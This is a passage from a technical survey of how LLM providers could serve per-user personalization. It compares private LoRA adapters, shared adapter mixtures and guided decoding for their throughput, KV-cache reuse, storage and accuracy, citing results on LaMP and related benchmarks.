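Private adapters are the worst case for the number of different adapters in a batch. When a few popular adapters serve many people, several requests in a batch often use the same one, and a server can delay some requests to group those that share an adapter. If every user has a private adapter, a batch of 256 users needs 256 adapters, twice as many as in the largest LoRazor test. The server could store a million adapters without slowing down further, but it would always run at the slow end of the range.

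On the 7-billion-parameter model, serving 128 adapters instead of 8 adds about 35 milliseconds of GPU time to a 200-token answer. The 500-token profile in the previous section added about 12 milliseconds, but that figure is for an ideal chip, while this one comes from a real system.

### Why distinct adapters are slow, and a remedy

Reading the adapters from memory accounts for little of the delay. An ideal H100 could read 128 adapters of OPPU's size in about 0.3 milliseconds, but the step on the 7-billion-parameter model took 44 milliseconds longer.

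Li, Wang and colleagues trace much of the problem to how vLLM divides the work. A GPU handles the corrections in tiles, each covering up to, say, 16 requests. For a batch of 256, vLLM prepares 16 tiles for every adapter, even one that only two requests are using. With 128 adapters serving two requests each, 1,920 of the 2,048 tiles are empty. The GPU does no multiplication for an empty tile, but it still has to schedule the tile and check that it is empty.

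GridTrim, one of LoRazor's two parts, prepares only as many tiles as the busiest adapter needs, and handles adapters with many requests separately so that they don't raise the tile count for the rest. With 128 adapters, GridTrim alone raised throughput by a factor of 2.33 on the smaller model and 2.44 on the larger. It performs every adapter calculation that vLLM would, so it doesn't reduce accuracy. The gains are about as large as the slowdown they address, which suggests that most of the slowdown came from the software rather than the chip's limits.

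The other part, StepTrim, switches from the adapter to the base model partway through an answer. To time the switch, Li, Wang and colleagues generated answers from the same point with and without the adapter, then trained a small predictor to recognize when dropping it would make a correct answer wrong. Using both parts raised throughput by factors of 2.56 and 3.02. Average accuracy fell by 1.82 percentage points (2.89 percent in relative terms), and the largest drop on any task was 2.8 points.

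The accuracy tests covered maths, database queries, medicine and science, where a program can check the answer. StepTrim might do more damage to a value tradeoff. An essay critique that starts out blunt under the user's adapter could return to the base model's usual tact once the adapter is gone, and a test that only marks answers correct or incorrect wouldn't detect the change. GridTrim looks like the better choice for private adapters, but it has only been tried on 128 copies of four trained adapters, not on a real collection of private ones. The timings should still carry over, because the copies occupied separate memory and ran as separate adapters.

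Other systems address different parts of the problem. Li, Wang and colleagues describe Punica, which introduced GPU programs for batching requests that use different adapters, and dLoRA, which switches between merged and separate adapters as demand changes. Toppings starts prefill on the CPU while the adapter is still loading. LoRAServe assigns adapters to machines in a cluster, and Chameleon keeps popular adapters in spare GPU memory.

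Keeping popular adapters loaded works well when people share them. *Co-occurrence Patterns of LoRA Adapters in Production Diffusion Model Inference Services* (Zhang, Liao and colleagues, 2026) studied 24 days of records from a commercial image generator run by Alibaba. The most popular 5 percent of its 874 adapters accounted for more than half of all uses, while the median adapter appeared only five times. Using one adapter made a request take 66 percent longer than using none. That figure may not apply to language models, which work differently from image generators. The rarely used adapters are a better guide to private adapters than the popular ones are, because a private adapter is loaded only when its owner makes a request.

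### Losing the shared cache

Giving each user a separate adapter also prevents users from sharing a KV cache, which can outweigh the adapter's savings. OPPU changes the matrices that compute queries and values, so the cached values for a text are different for every user. The keys also differ in every layer above the first, even though OPPU doesn't change the key matrix, because those layers receive altered input from the layer below. vLLM therefore includes the adapter's identity in the hash it uses to look up cached text.

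The writing app from the previous section has 5,000 tokens of shared instructions. With private adapters, the server must process them again for each user, which takes about 80 milliseconds on an ideal H100 running the 8-billion-parameter model. At 2 dollars an hour, that costs about 45 dollars per million conversations, whereas the written profile that the adapter replaces would cost about 7 dollars per million answers. Each user also needs a private 655-megabyte cache of the instructions instead of sharing one copy, so 32 users at once need 21 gigabytes.

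A user's later messages can reuse the private cache until it expires or the provider retrains the adapter. *LiveLoRA* (2026) addresses retraining by converting the cache of an ongoing conversation to fit the new adapter.

Activated LoRA avoids the loss of sharing by switching the adapter on partway through the input, after a short trigger sequence of tokens chosen by the developer. Before the trigger, the model uses only its base weights, so its keys and values are the same for every user. In the writing app, the trigger could come right after the shared instructions, so the server would need the private adapter only to process the user's own conversation.

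*Activated LoRA* (2025), which introduced the method, compares how the number of operations needed to generate the first token grows. If a base-model cache covers T tokens and n tokens are new, the number grows with (T + n)² for an ordinary adapter and with Tn for an activated one. With 5,000 cached tokens and 100 new ones, Tn is about 50 times smaller than (T + n)².

Li, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) added the method to vLLM in *Efficient Multi-Adapter LLM Serving via Cross-Model KV-Cache Reuse with Activated LoRA*. They removed the adapter's identity from the fingerprint for text before the trigger and made the adapter's correction skip those tokens. In conversations that switch between several adapters, the total time to produce 16 tokens fell by a factor of up to 58 compared with ordinary LoRA. Such a short output makes the speedup look as large as possible because the method mostly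 speeds up prefill, and a 200-token answer would gain proportionally much less.

The method was designed for specialist jobs, such as checking a draft for invented facts, where a model uses an adapter for only one step. An activated adapter can't influence how the model processes the shared instructions, and it needs a higher rank than an ordinary adapter for the same task. Li, Greenewald and colleagues also mention a slight loss of quality on complex tasks, including those with longer outputs. Chatbots usually handle tasks like these, so a provider would have to test whether personal adapters still work well as activated adapters.

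### Adapters written by another network

A hypernetwork, a neural network that outputs the weights of another network, can remove the need for a separate training run for each user. *Instant Personalized Large Language Model Adaptation via Hypernetwork* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces one called Profile-to-PEFT (P2P). The base model summarizes the user's history, and a search adds the past records most relevant to the current request. An embedding model turns this text into a list of numbers. The hypernetwork combines that list with a code for each layer and matrix, then outputs the corresponding A and B.

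Producing an adapter this way was 33 times faster than training one with OPPU. The provider first has to train the hypernetwork on many other users, and their variety matters more than their number. When Tan, Zhang and colleagues drew the training users from 50 clusters of similar people instead of 10, the score on classification tasks for unusual users rose from about 0.51 to 0.56. Adding more users of the same kinds made little difference.

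Sui and colleagues put the hypernetwork at 308 million parameters, or 615 megabytes. If the server generates each adapter when it is needed instead of saving it, nothing is stored per user, and the total is less than OPPU needs for about 72 or more users. Generating an adapter means rerunning the 4-billion-parameter embedding model, which takes about 8 milliseconds for a 1,000-token profile on an ideal H100, not counting the hypernetwork's own computation. P2P also searches the user's history again for each request, so the adapter can change from one message to the next. When it does, the cached conversation no longer matches the adapter.

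The two groups got different results on which method performs better. Tan, Zhang and colleagues found P2P slightly better than OPPU on average, with 58.0 against 56.8 percent accuracy on classification. In Sui and colleagues' replication, OPPU did better on five of six tasks, including film tags, where it scored 61.9 percent against 52.1. A likely reason is that Sui and colleagues tested users with very long histories, who gain the most from private training, while Tan, Zhang and colleagues picked users at random. The two groups also used different base models.

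Keeping the adapter on the user's own phone or laptop avoids much of the serving problem, because the device serves only one user and has no other users' requests to batch. *LoRA-generating hypernetworks for efficient on-device LLM generative personalization* (2026) describes a system that generates the adapter on the device, either once or at long intervals, and can then delete the hypernetwork's extra weights.

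Doc-to-LoRA uses a hypernetwork to turn a document into an adapter, so the model can answer questions about the document without having it in the prompt. Derehag (2026), in *Doc-to-LoRA Analysis*, examined whether these adapters could hold a chatbot's memories of a user. On one set of reading questions, answers based on the adapter scored 0.755 for overlap with the correct wording, compared with 0.882 when the model had the text in its prompt. When the model could answer a question from the text but not from the adapter, 46 percent of its wrong answers matched the answer to a different question about the same passage. Adding adapters for unrelated documents lowered accuracy further.

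Derehag got better results by compiling a user's consolidated memory, a condensed record of past episodes, into a single adapter. The individual episodes retrieved for each question stayed in the prompt as text. On PersonaMem-v2, a test of whether a model can infer preferences from past conversations, accuracy was 39.1 percent with the adapter and 39.0 percent with the same memories as text. But the adapter saved only a modest number of tokens, and whether it increased throughput depended on the model and batch size. For a profile of a few hundred tokens, there is little reason to expect an adapter to save enough computation to justify creating it.

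### What private adapters learn

Private adapters often match or beat prompts on LaMP, but not by enough to make prompts redundant. In the original OPPU tests, Llama-2-7B tagged 47.8 percent of films correctly without personalization and 60.0 percent with a private adapter. Putting four of the user's relevant past records in the prompt did slightly better, at 62.2 percent, and using both reached 64.5 percent. The adapter had a clearer advantage when the past records were a poor match for the request. Tan, Zeng and colleagues tested predictions of which paper a researcher would cite, using only the least relevant items in the researcher's history. The adapter was right 68.3 percent of the time, compared with 62.6 percent for a prompt containing a retrieved record.

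Tan, Zhang and colleagues found an even smaller gap on a newer model, Qwen2.5-7B. OPPU averaged 56.8 percent on classification, and a prompt with a written profile and retrieved records averaged 56.5. OPPU took 36 milliseconds per answer and the prompt took 67, so the adapter's main benefit was a shorter input. That comparison doesn't include the time needed to train the adapters, and it is weak evidence of how OPPU would perform on a busy server where every request needs a different adapter.

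An adapter can also make a model worse. Li (2026), in *User as Engram*, trained private adapters on invented facts about users, such as the name of their cardiologist. The adapters repeated the facts well. Li then asked indirect questions, such as where the user should go for a heart check-up. On a plain base model, which had learned only to continue text, 85 percent of users got worse results with their adapter than without it. On four models with instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, between 0 and 20 percent of users got worse results, and the average user got better ones.

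Li attributes the damage to the way an adapter changes the model's calculations for every input, including text unrelated to the user. On the plain model, a private adapter more than tripled the prediction error on unrelated text. A stronger model can reason well enough to hide the damage. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of instruction tuning, because the plain model had 1.2 billion parameters and the others had 3 to 8 billion. Li also proposes a competing method, which writes facts into a separate memory table. The range of 0 to 20 percent is more relevant to chatbot providers, since they serve instruction-tuned models. At the upper end of that range, one user in five would get lower-quality responses because of a feature meant to help.

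Most of these tests concern a user's style or facts about the user. A film tag or a headline reveals something about taste, but very little about how much risk a user wants an assistant to take with a medical question. Behaviour can even suggest the wrong preference. Someone who writes harsh product reviews may want gentle comments on their own poetry, and training an adapter to imitate the reviews would not capture that.

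Weights can encode a value tradeoff. Lee and colleagues' eleven trained models each balanced two aims differently. But those models learned from scores for the aims themselves, while a private adapter would have to learn from whatever records one person has left. Requests that force a choice between caution and helpfulness are probably rare in most people's histories, so even 960 records might contain only a few.

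It's also unclear whether users could change their tradeoff after an adapter has learned it. *Do Implicit Personalization and Explicit Styles Conflict?* (2026) reports that OPPU adapters fit a user's past style so tightly that the model stopped responding to instructions for a different one. If the same happened with values, a user whose adapter had learned caution might ask for a frank answer and not get it. It would be useful to train adapters on one person's choices between cautious and frank replies, compare them with a one-sentence written preference on new requests, and then ask for the opposite kind of reply.

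## Adapters shared among users

Two people who like blunt criticism could end up with nearly identical private adapters, and the provider would train and store almost the same thing twice. To measure this overlap, Sui and colleagues trained OPPU adapters separately for many users, extracted 32 common directions from one group's adapters, and checked how much of the change made by other users' adapters lay along those directions. On four tasks, the common directions captured between 54 and 68 percent of the change, measured by its squared size, compared with 0.8 percent for 32 random directions.

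Only part of this overlap reflects shared taste. Directions from random groupings of the same size also captured a good deal, though 14 to 21 percentage points less than directions from real users. The cause hardly matters for storage, because the provider can store the common part once either way.

### A weighted sum of adapters

A mixture of adapters has a fixed bank of shared adapters, a routing rule that picks a few of them and gives each a weight, and usually a small personal remainder. For user u, an adapted layer with input x_u computes

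$$y_u=Wx_u+\sum_{k\in S}g_k\,B_k(A_kx_u)+p_u$$

S is the set of adapters that the rule picked, g_k is the weight on adapter k, and p_u is the personal remainder. The weights sum to one. Some systems set them once per user, and others set them again for every query.

Suppose a writing app has three shared adapters, trained on the comments of blunt editors, gentle editors and editors who go into detail. The app compares each new user's history with the three groups, keeps the two most similar groups, and divides each similarity by the sum of the two. For the current input, the base weights alone would set one number in the layer's output to 1. The blunt adapter would change that number by −0.6, the gentle one by +0.9 and the detailed one by +0.3.

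| User | Similarity (blunt, gentle, detailed) | Weights | Change from shared adapters | Personal remainder | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.8, 0.1, 0.4 | 2/3, 0, 1/3 | −0.30 | −0.05 | 0.65 |
| Ben | 0.1, 0.6, 0.2 | 0, 3/4, 1/4 | +0.75 | +0.10 | 1.85 |

Ana and Ben both use the detailed adapter but get quite different results. A third user would need new weights and a new remainder, but no new adapter.

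### LINEUP: eight private numbers

Sui and colleagues built a system called LINEUP on this plan. Its bank holds 32 adapters of rank 4, which they trained together on many users' records instead of cutting them out of finished private adapters. It handles a request like this:

1. A shared matrix scores each of the 32 adapters against a 256-number summary of the user's history. The best 4 or 16, depending on the task, become candidates.
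2. A second matrix scores the adapters against the current query. LINEUP adds these scores to the first set and keeps the best four candidates.
3. A softmax, which turns scores into positive weights that sum to one, sets the mixture.
4. In one to three middle layers, LINEUP adds a personal correction to the model's internal state. Shared matrices compute the correction from a code of eight numbers, the only part that LINEUP trains for each user.

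For a new user, LINEUP predicts a starting code from the user's history and adjusts it in ten short training steps. It also takes the query into account, because the same user's needs vary between requests. Differences between a user's own queries accounted for 83 percent of the variation in how useful a shared direction was on film tags, and 61 percent on news categories.

LINEUP had the best average on all six LaMP tasks. For the three writing tasks, the score is ROUGE-1, which measures how many words an answer shares with what the user actually wrote.

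| Task | Measure | No personalization | OPPU | Best rival | LINEUP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film tags | Accuracy | 47.0% | 61.9% | 63.2% | 64.5% |
| News categories | Accuracy | 78.3% | 80.1% | 81.8% | 82.2% |
| Product ratings | Average error in stars | 0.221 | 0.181 | 0.172 | 0.152 |
| News headlines | ROUGE-1 | 0.186 | 0.216 | 0.218 | 0.222 |
| Paper titles | ROUGE-1 | 0.477 | 0.535 | 0.537 | 0.564 |
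| Tweet paraphrases | ROUGE-1 | 0.520 | 0.564 | 0.564 | 0.594 |

LINEUP outperformed the best baseline by small margins on news categories and headlines. Its lead was larger on three tasks with longer outputs, where the only personalized baselines were OPPU and a prompt with retrieved records. Its ROUGE-1 on product reviews was 0.402, compared with 0.346 for OPPU.

Most of the benefit comes from the shared adapters. Without the personal code, LINEUP still tagged 63.4 percent of films correctly, so the code's eight numbers added about one percentage point. Choosing the candidates at random lowered accuracy to 49.7 percent, close to the score with no personalization.

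LINEUP's shared parts take up 151 megabytes and each user's code takes 16 bytes, so the total for 1,024 users is still about 151 megabytes. OPPU would need 8.6 gigabytes. Sui and colleagues calculate that two other systems that reuse adapters, Per-Pcs and MTA, would need 18.1 and 22.5 gigabytes. These figures are all calculated from parameter counts and leave out the history summaries that LINEUP needs for routing, which would add only half a megabyte at 16 bits per number.

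### Other ways to divide shared and private parts

The 18.1 gigabytes for Per-Pcs depend on an assumption about what the server stores. In *Personalized Pieces*, Tan, Liu and Jiang (2024) trained private adapters for 50 representative users, called sharers, and split each adapter into pieces, one for each place where it changes the model. To serve a new user, Per-Pcs runs the person's history through the model, scores the pieces at each place, and blends the best ones. This requires no training for the new user, and the provider has to store only which pieces Per-Pcs chose and their weights.

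Sui and colleagues counted a complete assembled adapter of 16.8 megabytes for every user. If the server stored the shared pieces once and only the choices and weights for each user, the total for 1,024 users would be about 0.9 gigabytes, nearly all of it the shared pieces. LINEUP's storage would then be 6 times smaller instead of 120 times. However, the server would have to reassemble a user's adapter whenever that user returned.

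Per-Pcs has a weaker record on quality. Tan, Liu and Jiang report that it reached an average of 99 percent of OPPU's performance on classification and rating tasks, but on film tags it scored 41.0 percent and OPPU 46.3. In Sui and colleagues' tests, which used people with long histories, the film-tag scores were 50.3 percent for Per-Pcs and 61.9 for OPPU.

*MTA* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) also starts from complete adapters for representative users. It blends the two that best match a new user, using the similarity rule from the worked example, and then trains a private rank-4 adapter on top. In a film-tagging test on users with only ten records each, the blend alone scored 36.1 percent, the private adapter alone 29.2 percent, and the two together 44.4 percent, compared with 41.7 percent for OPPU.

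An adapter's size depends on how many weight matrices it covers as well as on its rank. MTA's private part has rank 4 but contains 9.99 million parameters, more than twice as many as OPPU's rank-8 adapter, because it covers seven weight matrices in each layer instead of two. MTA also folds the blended adapter into the base weights before training the private part. Users on a busy server could then no longer share a batch, so a provider would have to keep the blend separate.

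CARD makes the private part much smaller by moving it to the end of the model. Song, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *CARD*, sort users into clusters by writing style and train one adapter per cluster. Each user also has a vector λ_u of 128 numbers, which adjusts the scores that the model gives to possible next tokens:

$$\tilde{\ell}_t=\ell_t+\beta\,U\big(Ph_t\odot\lambda_u\big)$$

ℓ_t holds the token scores from the model with its cluster adapter, and h_t is the model's internal state. The shared matrix P reduces that state to 128 numbers, ⊙ multiplies each of them by the matching number in λ_u, and the shared matrix U turns the result into a change in each token's score. β sets the strength. To save work, CARD changes only the scores of the likeliest tokens. It learns λ_u by comparing what the user wrote with what the cluster adapter wrote in response to the same prompt, so the vector captures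 how the user differs from the cluster.

On news headlines, CARD's ROUGE-1 was 0.218, compared with 0.146 for the unpersonalized model. It fell to 0.148 without the personal vector and to 0.207 without the cluster adapter. By this measure, the personal vector seems to contribute more than the cluster adapter, whereas in LINEUP most of the gain came from the shared part. But ROUGE-1 measures word overlap, which seems to understate the benefit of cluster adapters. When people rated how well the answers suited the user, cluster adapters alone raised scores by 70 to 94 percent over the unpersonalized model. CARD's lead over OPPU is less convincing, because OPPU scored 0.152 here, barely above the unpersonalized model, but clearly beat one in Sui and colleagues' tests.

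For latency and storage, Song, Wu and colleagues give growth rates and no measured times:

| | Prompt with retrieved records | Private adapter | CARD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added latency per query grows with | Length of the user's history | Time to load and merge the adapter | Number of rescored tokens × 128 |
| Storage per user grows with | Length of the user's history | Rank × layer width × number of layers | 128 numbers |

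The comparison slightly favors CARD because a server like S-LoRA doesn't merge private adapters, and CARD's entry omits the work of running the cluster adapter. Song, Wu and colleagues present CARD as a way to avoid long prompts, but their formulas still insert the user's history into the input, which would add prefill. CARD does have a storage advantage, since a million personal vectors would fit in 256 megabytes at 16 bits per number.

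TAP-PER, from *Beyond Retrieval* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), uses the same adapter for everybody and puts the personal part in the input. Each user has a soft prompt of eight vectors, or 32,768 numbers. For every query, a shared network searches the user's cached history, giving more weight to recent and relevant records, and produces eight more vectors. TAP-PER sums the two sets, so the input grows by only eight positions. In film tagging, the query vectors raised accuracy from 59.5 to 65.7 percent, and adding the user's own vectors raised it to 75.1 percent, compared with 67.9 percent for OPPU.

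Cao and colleagues measured the delay on an A800 GPU. Searching the history and producing the vectors took 0.73 milliseconds with 100 records and 1.04 milliseconds with 1,000, while the model took 108 milliseconds to produce the first token after a 1,024-token prompt. They also report that TAP-PER has 130 times fewer private parameters than OPPU, but that count excludes the cached history, which takes 8.2 megabytes per user for 1,000 records, about as much as OPPU's whole adapter (8.4 megabytes).

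| Method | Shared | Private | Computed for each request |
|---|---|---|---|
| LINEUP | 32 small adapters, routing and correction matrices | 8 numbers | Choice and weights of four adapters, personal correction |
| Per-Pcs | Pieces of 50 users' adapters | Choice of pieces and their weights | Correction from the assembled adapter |
| MTA | Complete adapters of representative users | Rank-4 adapter, weights for two shared adapters | Corrections from the blend and the private adapter |
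| CARD | One adapter per cluster, two matrices | 128 numbers | Correction from the cluster adapter, new scores for likely tokens |
| TAP-PER | One adapter, one network for searching histories | 32,768 numbers, cached history | Search of the history, eight input vectors |

LINEUP, CARD and TAP-PER each outperformed OPPU in their own tests, but none was tested against the other two, and the tests used different base models. The choice among them therefore depends more on serving cost than on accuracy.

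### Routing by values

The LaMP tasks mostly concern taste and style. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to values in *CuMA*, with eight shared adapters, two of which are active at a time. The routing rule uses a demographic profile, such as "A 55-year-old Buddhist resident of Thailand", and the model's internal state. They tested *CuMA* by having the model predict how a person with a given profile answered questions from the World Values Survey.

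With Llama-3.1-8B, CuMA was right 50.5 percent of the time, compared with 37.1 percent for describing the person in a prompt and 45.3 percent for retraining all the model's weights on everyone's answers. Sun and colleagues argue that a single set of weights drifts toward an average when groups disagree, and that separate adapters prevent this. CuMA's lead over full retraining supports their argument, since it trained only 4 percent as many parameters. The comparison with prompting is less fair, because the prompted model wasn't trained on the survey.

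A demographic profile is a poor substitute for a user's own choice of value tradeoff because it only predicts what people like the user tend to think. A user who disagrees with them has no way to make the routing reflect that. *MAPES* (2026) comes closer to letting users choose. It trains one shared adapter per value and writes a target score from 1 to 5 into the system prompt, so a user could ask for a 2 on one value and a 5 on another. Serving both requests in one answer requires combining the adapters, which is a model fusion problem.

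### Where sharing breaks down

Routing rules choose a match for every user, even when none fits well. CARD assigns each user to the nearest cluster, however far away it is. MTA's weights depend only on the ratio between similarities, so a user with similarities of 0.08 and 0.04 gets the same 2/3 and 1/3 weights as Ana, whose similarities were ten times higher. LINEUP lost almost 14 points on film tags when tested with random candidates, which suggests how much a bad match can hurt performance. A provider could set a minimum similarity and give anyone below it the base model with a written preference.

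When Sun and colleagues left certain profiles out of training, CuMA's accuracy on them fell by an average of 2.5 points, compared with 7.7 to 14.5 for the other trained methods. But the training data still included other profiles from the same cultural regions, so the test provides little evidence about how accurate CuMA would be for people who resemble nobody in that data.

Sharing usually helps users with few records. On news categories, LINEUP reached 80.6 percent with a single record, ahead of OPPU's 79.3. PerFit, which trains private adjustments to the model's internal state, came closest to LINEUP with full histories but fell to 67.9 percent with a single record, well below the unpersonalized model. A rule that routes by history cannot work for users with no records. TAP-PER gives them the ordinary task model until they have used it for a while. A few questions at sign-up might work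 better, particularly for values, which a short history is unlikely to reveal.

Routing by query can spread a batch over many adapters. Suppose each request picks 4 of LINEUP's 32 adapters at random. A batch of 8 requests would use about 21 different adapters, and a batch of 32 would use nearly all of them. With private adapters, the same batches would use 8 and 32. Sharing reduces the number of distinct adapters only in large batches. A batch of 256 requests would use at most 32 shared adapters, compared with 256 private ones. The server also has to apply the shared adapters separately and add up the results, because treating each combination as its own adapter would mean 35,960 possible sets of four, each with endless possible weights.

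*AdaFuse* (2026) found that adapters chosen during generation slowed decoding substantially even though they added few parameters and little computation. *Queryable LoRA* (2026) traced most of the remaining delay in its own design to choosing the adapters and launching many small GPU programs. Better software reduces the delay. In *MoLoRA* (2026), handling four adapters token by token in one pass was more than four times as fast as processing each adapter's share separately. That result compares two ways of running several adapters, so it doesn't show that switching between them is as fast as using one.

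Changing the mixture can also invalidate the KV cache, because LINEUP's adapters alter the cached values, as OPPU's do. In a long conversation, the server would have to reprocess the earlier messages after each new one, or reuse the old cache and accept some error. The LaMP tasks consist of single requests, so this problem doesn't arise in them. Choosing the mixture once, at the start of a conversation, would avoid the problem, but the mixture would not adapt to later queries.

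CARD and TAP-PER avoid much of this problem. CARD applies its personal vector after the last layer and doesn't change the keys and values, so everyone in a cluster can share the cached instructions. With 20 clusters, the writing app would need 20 copies of the 655-megabyte cache for its 5,000 shared tokens, or 13 gigabytes in total, regardless of the number of users. TAP-PER uses a single adapter, so all users could share one copy if the shared instructions came before the personal vectors.

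## Guided decoding and activation steering

Guided decoding adjusts the scores of possible next tokens, as CARD's personal vector does, but the adjustments come from guide models that each rate tokens for one aim, such as helpfulness or tact. The base model's weights stay the same for everyone, and the user's preference vector sets how much each guide counts. A provider can offer a new tradeoff by changing a few numbers in that vector, but it has to run the guides for every token.

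### From the combined objective to the next token

The exact solution of the combined objective multiplies the base model's probability for a whole reply by an exponential of the reply's weighted score. A server that writes one token at a time needs scores for single tokens instead. Xu, Sehwag and colleagues (2024), in *GenARM*, get them by using a language model as the reward model and defining a reply's reward as its log-probability under that model:

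$$r_i(x,y)=\sum_t \log \pi_i(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

Here π_i is the guide for aim i, y_t is the token at position t, and y_{<t} stands for the tokens before it. Putting this reward into the exact solution turns the exponential of a sum into a product, with one factor for each guide at each token. The probability of the next token becomes

$$p(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{base}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\prod_i \pi_i(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})^{\alpha_i/\beta}$$

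where ∝ means that the server rescales the results to sum to one. A guide with a weight of zero drops out, because any number to the power of zero is one.

In principle, defining rewards as log-probabilities does not limit how they can rank replies. Xu and colleagues prove that for any reward function there is a log-probability that differs from it only by an amount depending on the prompt, so the two rank replies to the same prompt identically. The token-by-token formula is still an approximation, because it rescales probabilities at every step, whereas the exact solution rescales those of whole replies once. The results can differ when a token leads to unusually good or bad continuations.

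Suppose a user asks for comments on an essay, and the reply so far reads "Your introduction is". There are two guides and three candidates for the next token. With β set to 0.5, a weight of 0.8 becomes an exponent of 1.6, and a weight of 0.2 becomes 0.4.

| Next token | Base model | Bluntness guide | Tact guide | Result with 80% bluntness | Result with 80% tact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| weak | 20% | 60% | 10% | 49% | 3% |
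| unclear | 30% | 30% | 30% | 37% | 23% |
| promising | 50% | 10% | 60% | 14% | 74% |

With 80 percent of the weight on bluntness, "weak" gets 0.2 × 0.6^1.6 × 0.1^0.4, or 0.035. The other two tokens get 0.027 and 0.010, so "weak" has 49 percent of the total. An even split gives 17, 39 and 43 percent. "Unclear" gains most because neither guide gives it a low probability. Since the probabilities are multiplied, a very low probability from even one guide can nearly rule a token out.

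The weights also need scaling before they mean much to a user. To trade helpfulness against harmlessness, Xu and colleagues raised the helpfulness exponent from 0 to 1 while lowering the harmlessness exponent from 5 to 0. A provider that offers a slider has to work out such ranges for each pair of guides.

### What each variant runs for every token

ARGS, an early version of guided decoding, uses an ordinary reward model that rates complete replies. At each step, it appends each of the base model's likeliest tokens to the answer so far and has the reward model rate the results. It then picks the token with the highest sum of log-probability and weighted rating. But the reward model was trained only on complete replies, so it may misjudge partial ones. An answer that begins "You could hunt deer, but" might still turn into advice or a refusal. Xu and colleagues found that ARGS often produced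 gibberish as its answers got longer.

GenARM uses the language-model guides in the formula above. One forward pass (a single run through the model's layers) scores every token in the vocabulary. Training uses the usual pairs of preferred and rejected replies and adjusts the guide until the preferred reply has the higher total log-probability. In two answers about dealing with people who disagree with you, a harmlessness guide gave high scores to "respect" and "kind" and low ones to "ignore" and "cruel". With three aims, GenARM runs three guides for each token.

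PARM gets by with one. Lin and colleagues train a single guide that takes the preference vector as an input, using an adapter with a small extra matrix in the middle:

$$W'=W+s\,B\,C(\alpha)\,A$$

A and B are the usual thin matrices, s is a fixed scale, and C(α) depends partly on the user's weights. In their tests the adapter has rank 8, and the part of C that varies is a 4 by 4 block, so a preference vector changes only 16 numbers for each adapted matrix. At every training step they draw a random preference vector, build the guide for it, and weight the loss on each aim accordingly. *PAD* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also guides decoding with personalized token scores, and reports that the method extends to preferences absent from training.

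Other variants keep the ordinary reward model but give it more text to rate. Transfer-Q samples 10 candidates for each token, continues each for 20 tokens, and keeps the candidate with the best-rated continuation, which takes about 200 trial tokens for each token in the answer. CARDS generates several versions of a short segment and uses the reward model to choose among them.

Best-of-N is the simplest of these methods. The base model generates N complete answers, and the reward model's scores, weighted by the preference vector, determine which one the user gets. Because the preference vector affects only this final choice, the user gets the closest match among answers the base model was already likely to generate. With N at 16, the base model does 16 times the work. A server with room in its batch can generate the 16 answers in parallel to shorten the wait, but they still take up 16 places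 in the batch, and the user can't see the first word until the last answer is finished.

Xu and colleagues timed four of these methods on a single RTX A6000 GPU, with a 7-billion-parameter base model and a reward model or guide of the same size. They also had GPT-4 compare each method's answers on 300 prompts with those of a DPO-trained model.

| Method | Source of the score | Time for 128 tokens | Preferred to DPO (ties count half) |
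|---|---|---|---|
| GenARM | One forward pass of a guide | 7.28 s | 51.4% |
| ARGS | Ratings of unfinished answers | 7.74 s | 26.9% |
| CARDS | Ratings of short segments | 87.09 s | 41.9% |
| Transfer-Q | Ratings of trial continuations | 130.53 s | 33.7% |

Transfer-Q tries ten continuations of 20 tokens each for every token it outputs, but it took only 18 times as long as GenARM. The continuations can run in parallel, so the delay grows mainly with their length. Despite the extra computation, Transfer-Q's output was no better than GenARM's. GenARM matched DPO in quality. A DPO-trained model runs without a guide but is fixed to one tradeoff.

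The timings don't include the base model running alone, so a provider can't use them to calculate how much time guidance adds. A guide model as large as the base model should roughly double both the arithmetic and the reading of weights.

### One guide or three

Lin and colleagues timed a more practical setup, in which models with 1.1 billion parameters guide Llama-2-7B toward helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. They compared PARM with GenARM and with MOD-w2s, a version of output mixing that uses small models.

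| Method | Guides running | Time for 512 tokens | Hypervolume | Mean inner product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PARM | 1 | 38.96 s | 82.12 | 1.42 |
| GenARM | 3 | 48.39 s | 44.38 | 0.93 |
| MOD-w2s | 3 | 58.98 s | 42.92 | 0.92 |

Hypervolume measures the space enclosed by a method's Pareto front, so a higher number means better results across the range of tradeoffs. The mean inner product is the sum of each aim's score times the user's weight on it, averaged over preference vectors. It is high when the aims with the most weight also score best.

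In Lin and colleagues' test, using one guide instead of several cut inference time by only about 20 percent, less than the k-fold speedup they claim for replacing k guides with one. The base model accounts for most of the computation either way, and going from three guides to one reduces the parameters in use by 21 percent, from 10.3 to 8.1 billion.

This table has no unguided baseline either, but it allows a rough estimate. If three guides take three times as long as one, each adds 4.7 seconds and the base model alone would need about 34 seconds. PARM would then add 14 percent and GenARM 41 percent. MOD-w2s runs as many small models as GenARM but took ten seconds longer, so the code also affects the running time and the estimate can't be exact.

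PARM's better scores may matter more to users than its speed. In a second test, with two aims and 7-billion-parameter guides, GenARM had a higher hypervolume than mixing the outputs of two fully trained models, 99.3 against 90.0. But its mean inner product was 0.80, the lowest of the four methods tested, while PARM reached 2.59. GenARM's results were good but bunched together, so changing the weights didn't reliably change the answers. Lin and colleagues attribute this to training the guides separately, which leaves conflicts between them unresolved until generation. Reward models scored the answers in both tests, so we don't yet know whether people would notice the finer control.

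### How a guide's size affects the overhead

The extra arithmetic depends on the guide's size relative to the base model. *DoubtLess* (Luo and Chen, 2026) uses a 0.6-billion-parameter guide to make a 32-billion-parameter model reason more briefly before it answers. The small model reads the reasoning so far twice, once with a prompt for brevity and once with a prompt for thorough checking. The server then multiplies the large model's probability for each token by the ratio of the small model's two probabilities for that token, raised to a chosen power. The method requires no training, and the two passes add about 4 percent to the arithmetic.

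DoubtLess shortened the reasoning by 31 percent across seven benchmarks, with accuracy within a point of the original. The average response time fell from 156 seconds to 119 because the model wrote fewer tokens. A guide that made answers more cautious or detailed wouldn't save that time and might make the answers longer.

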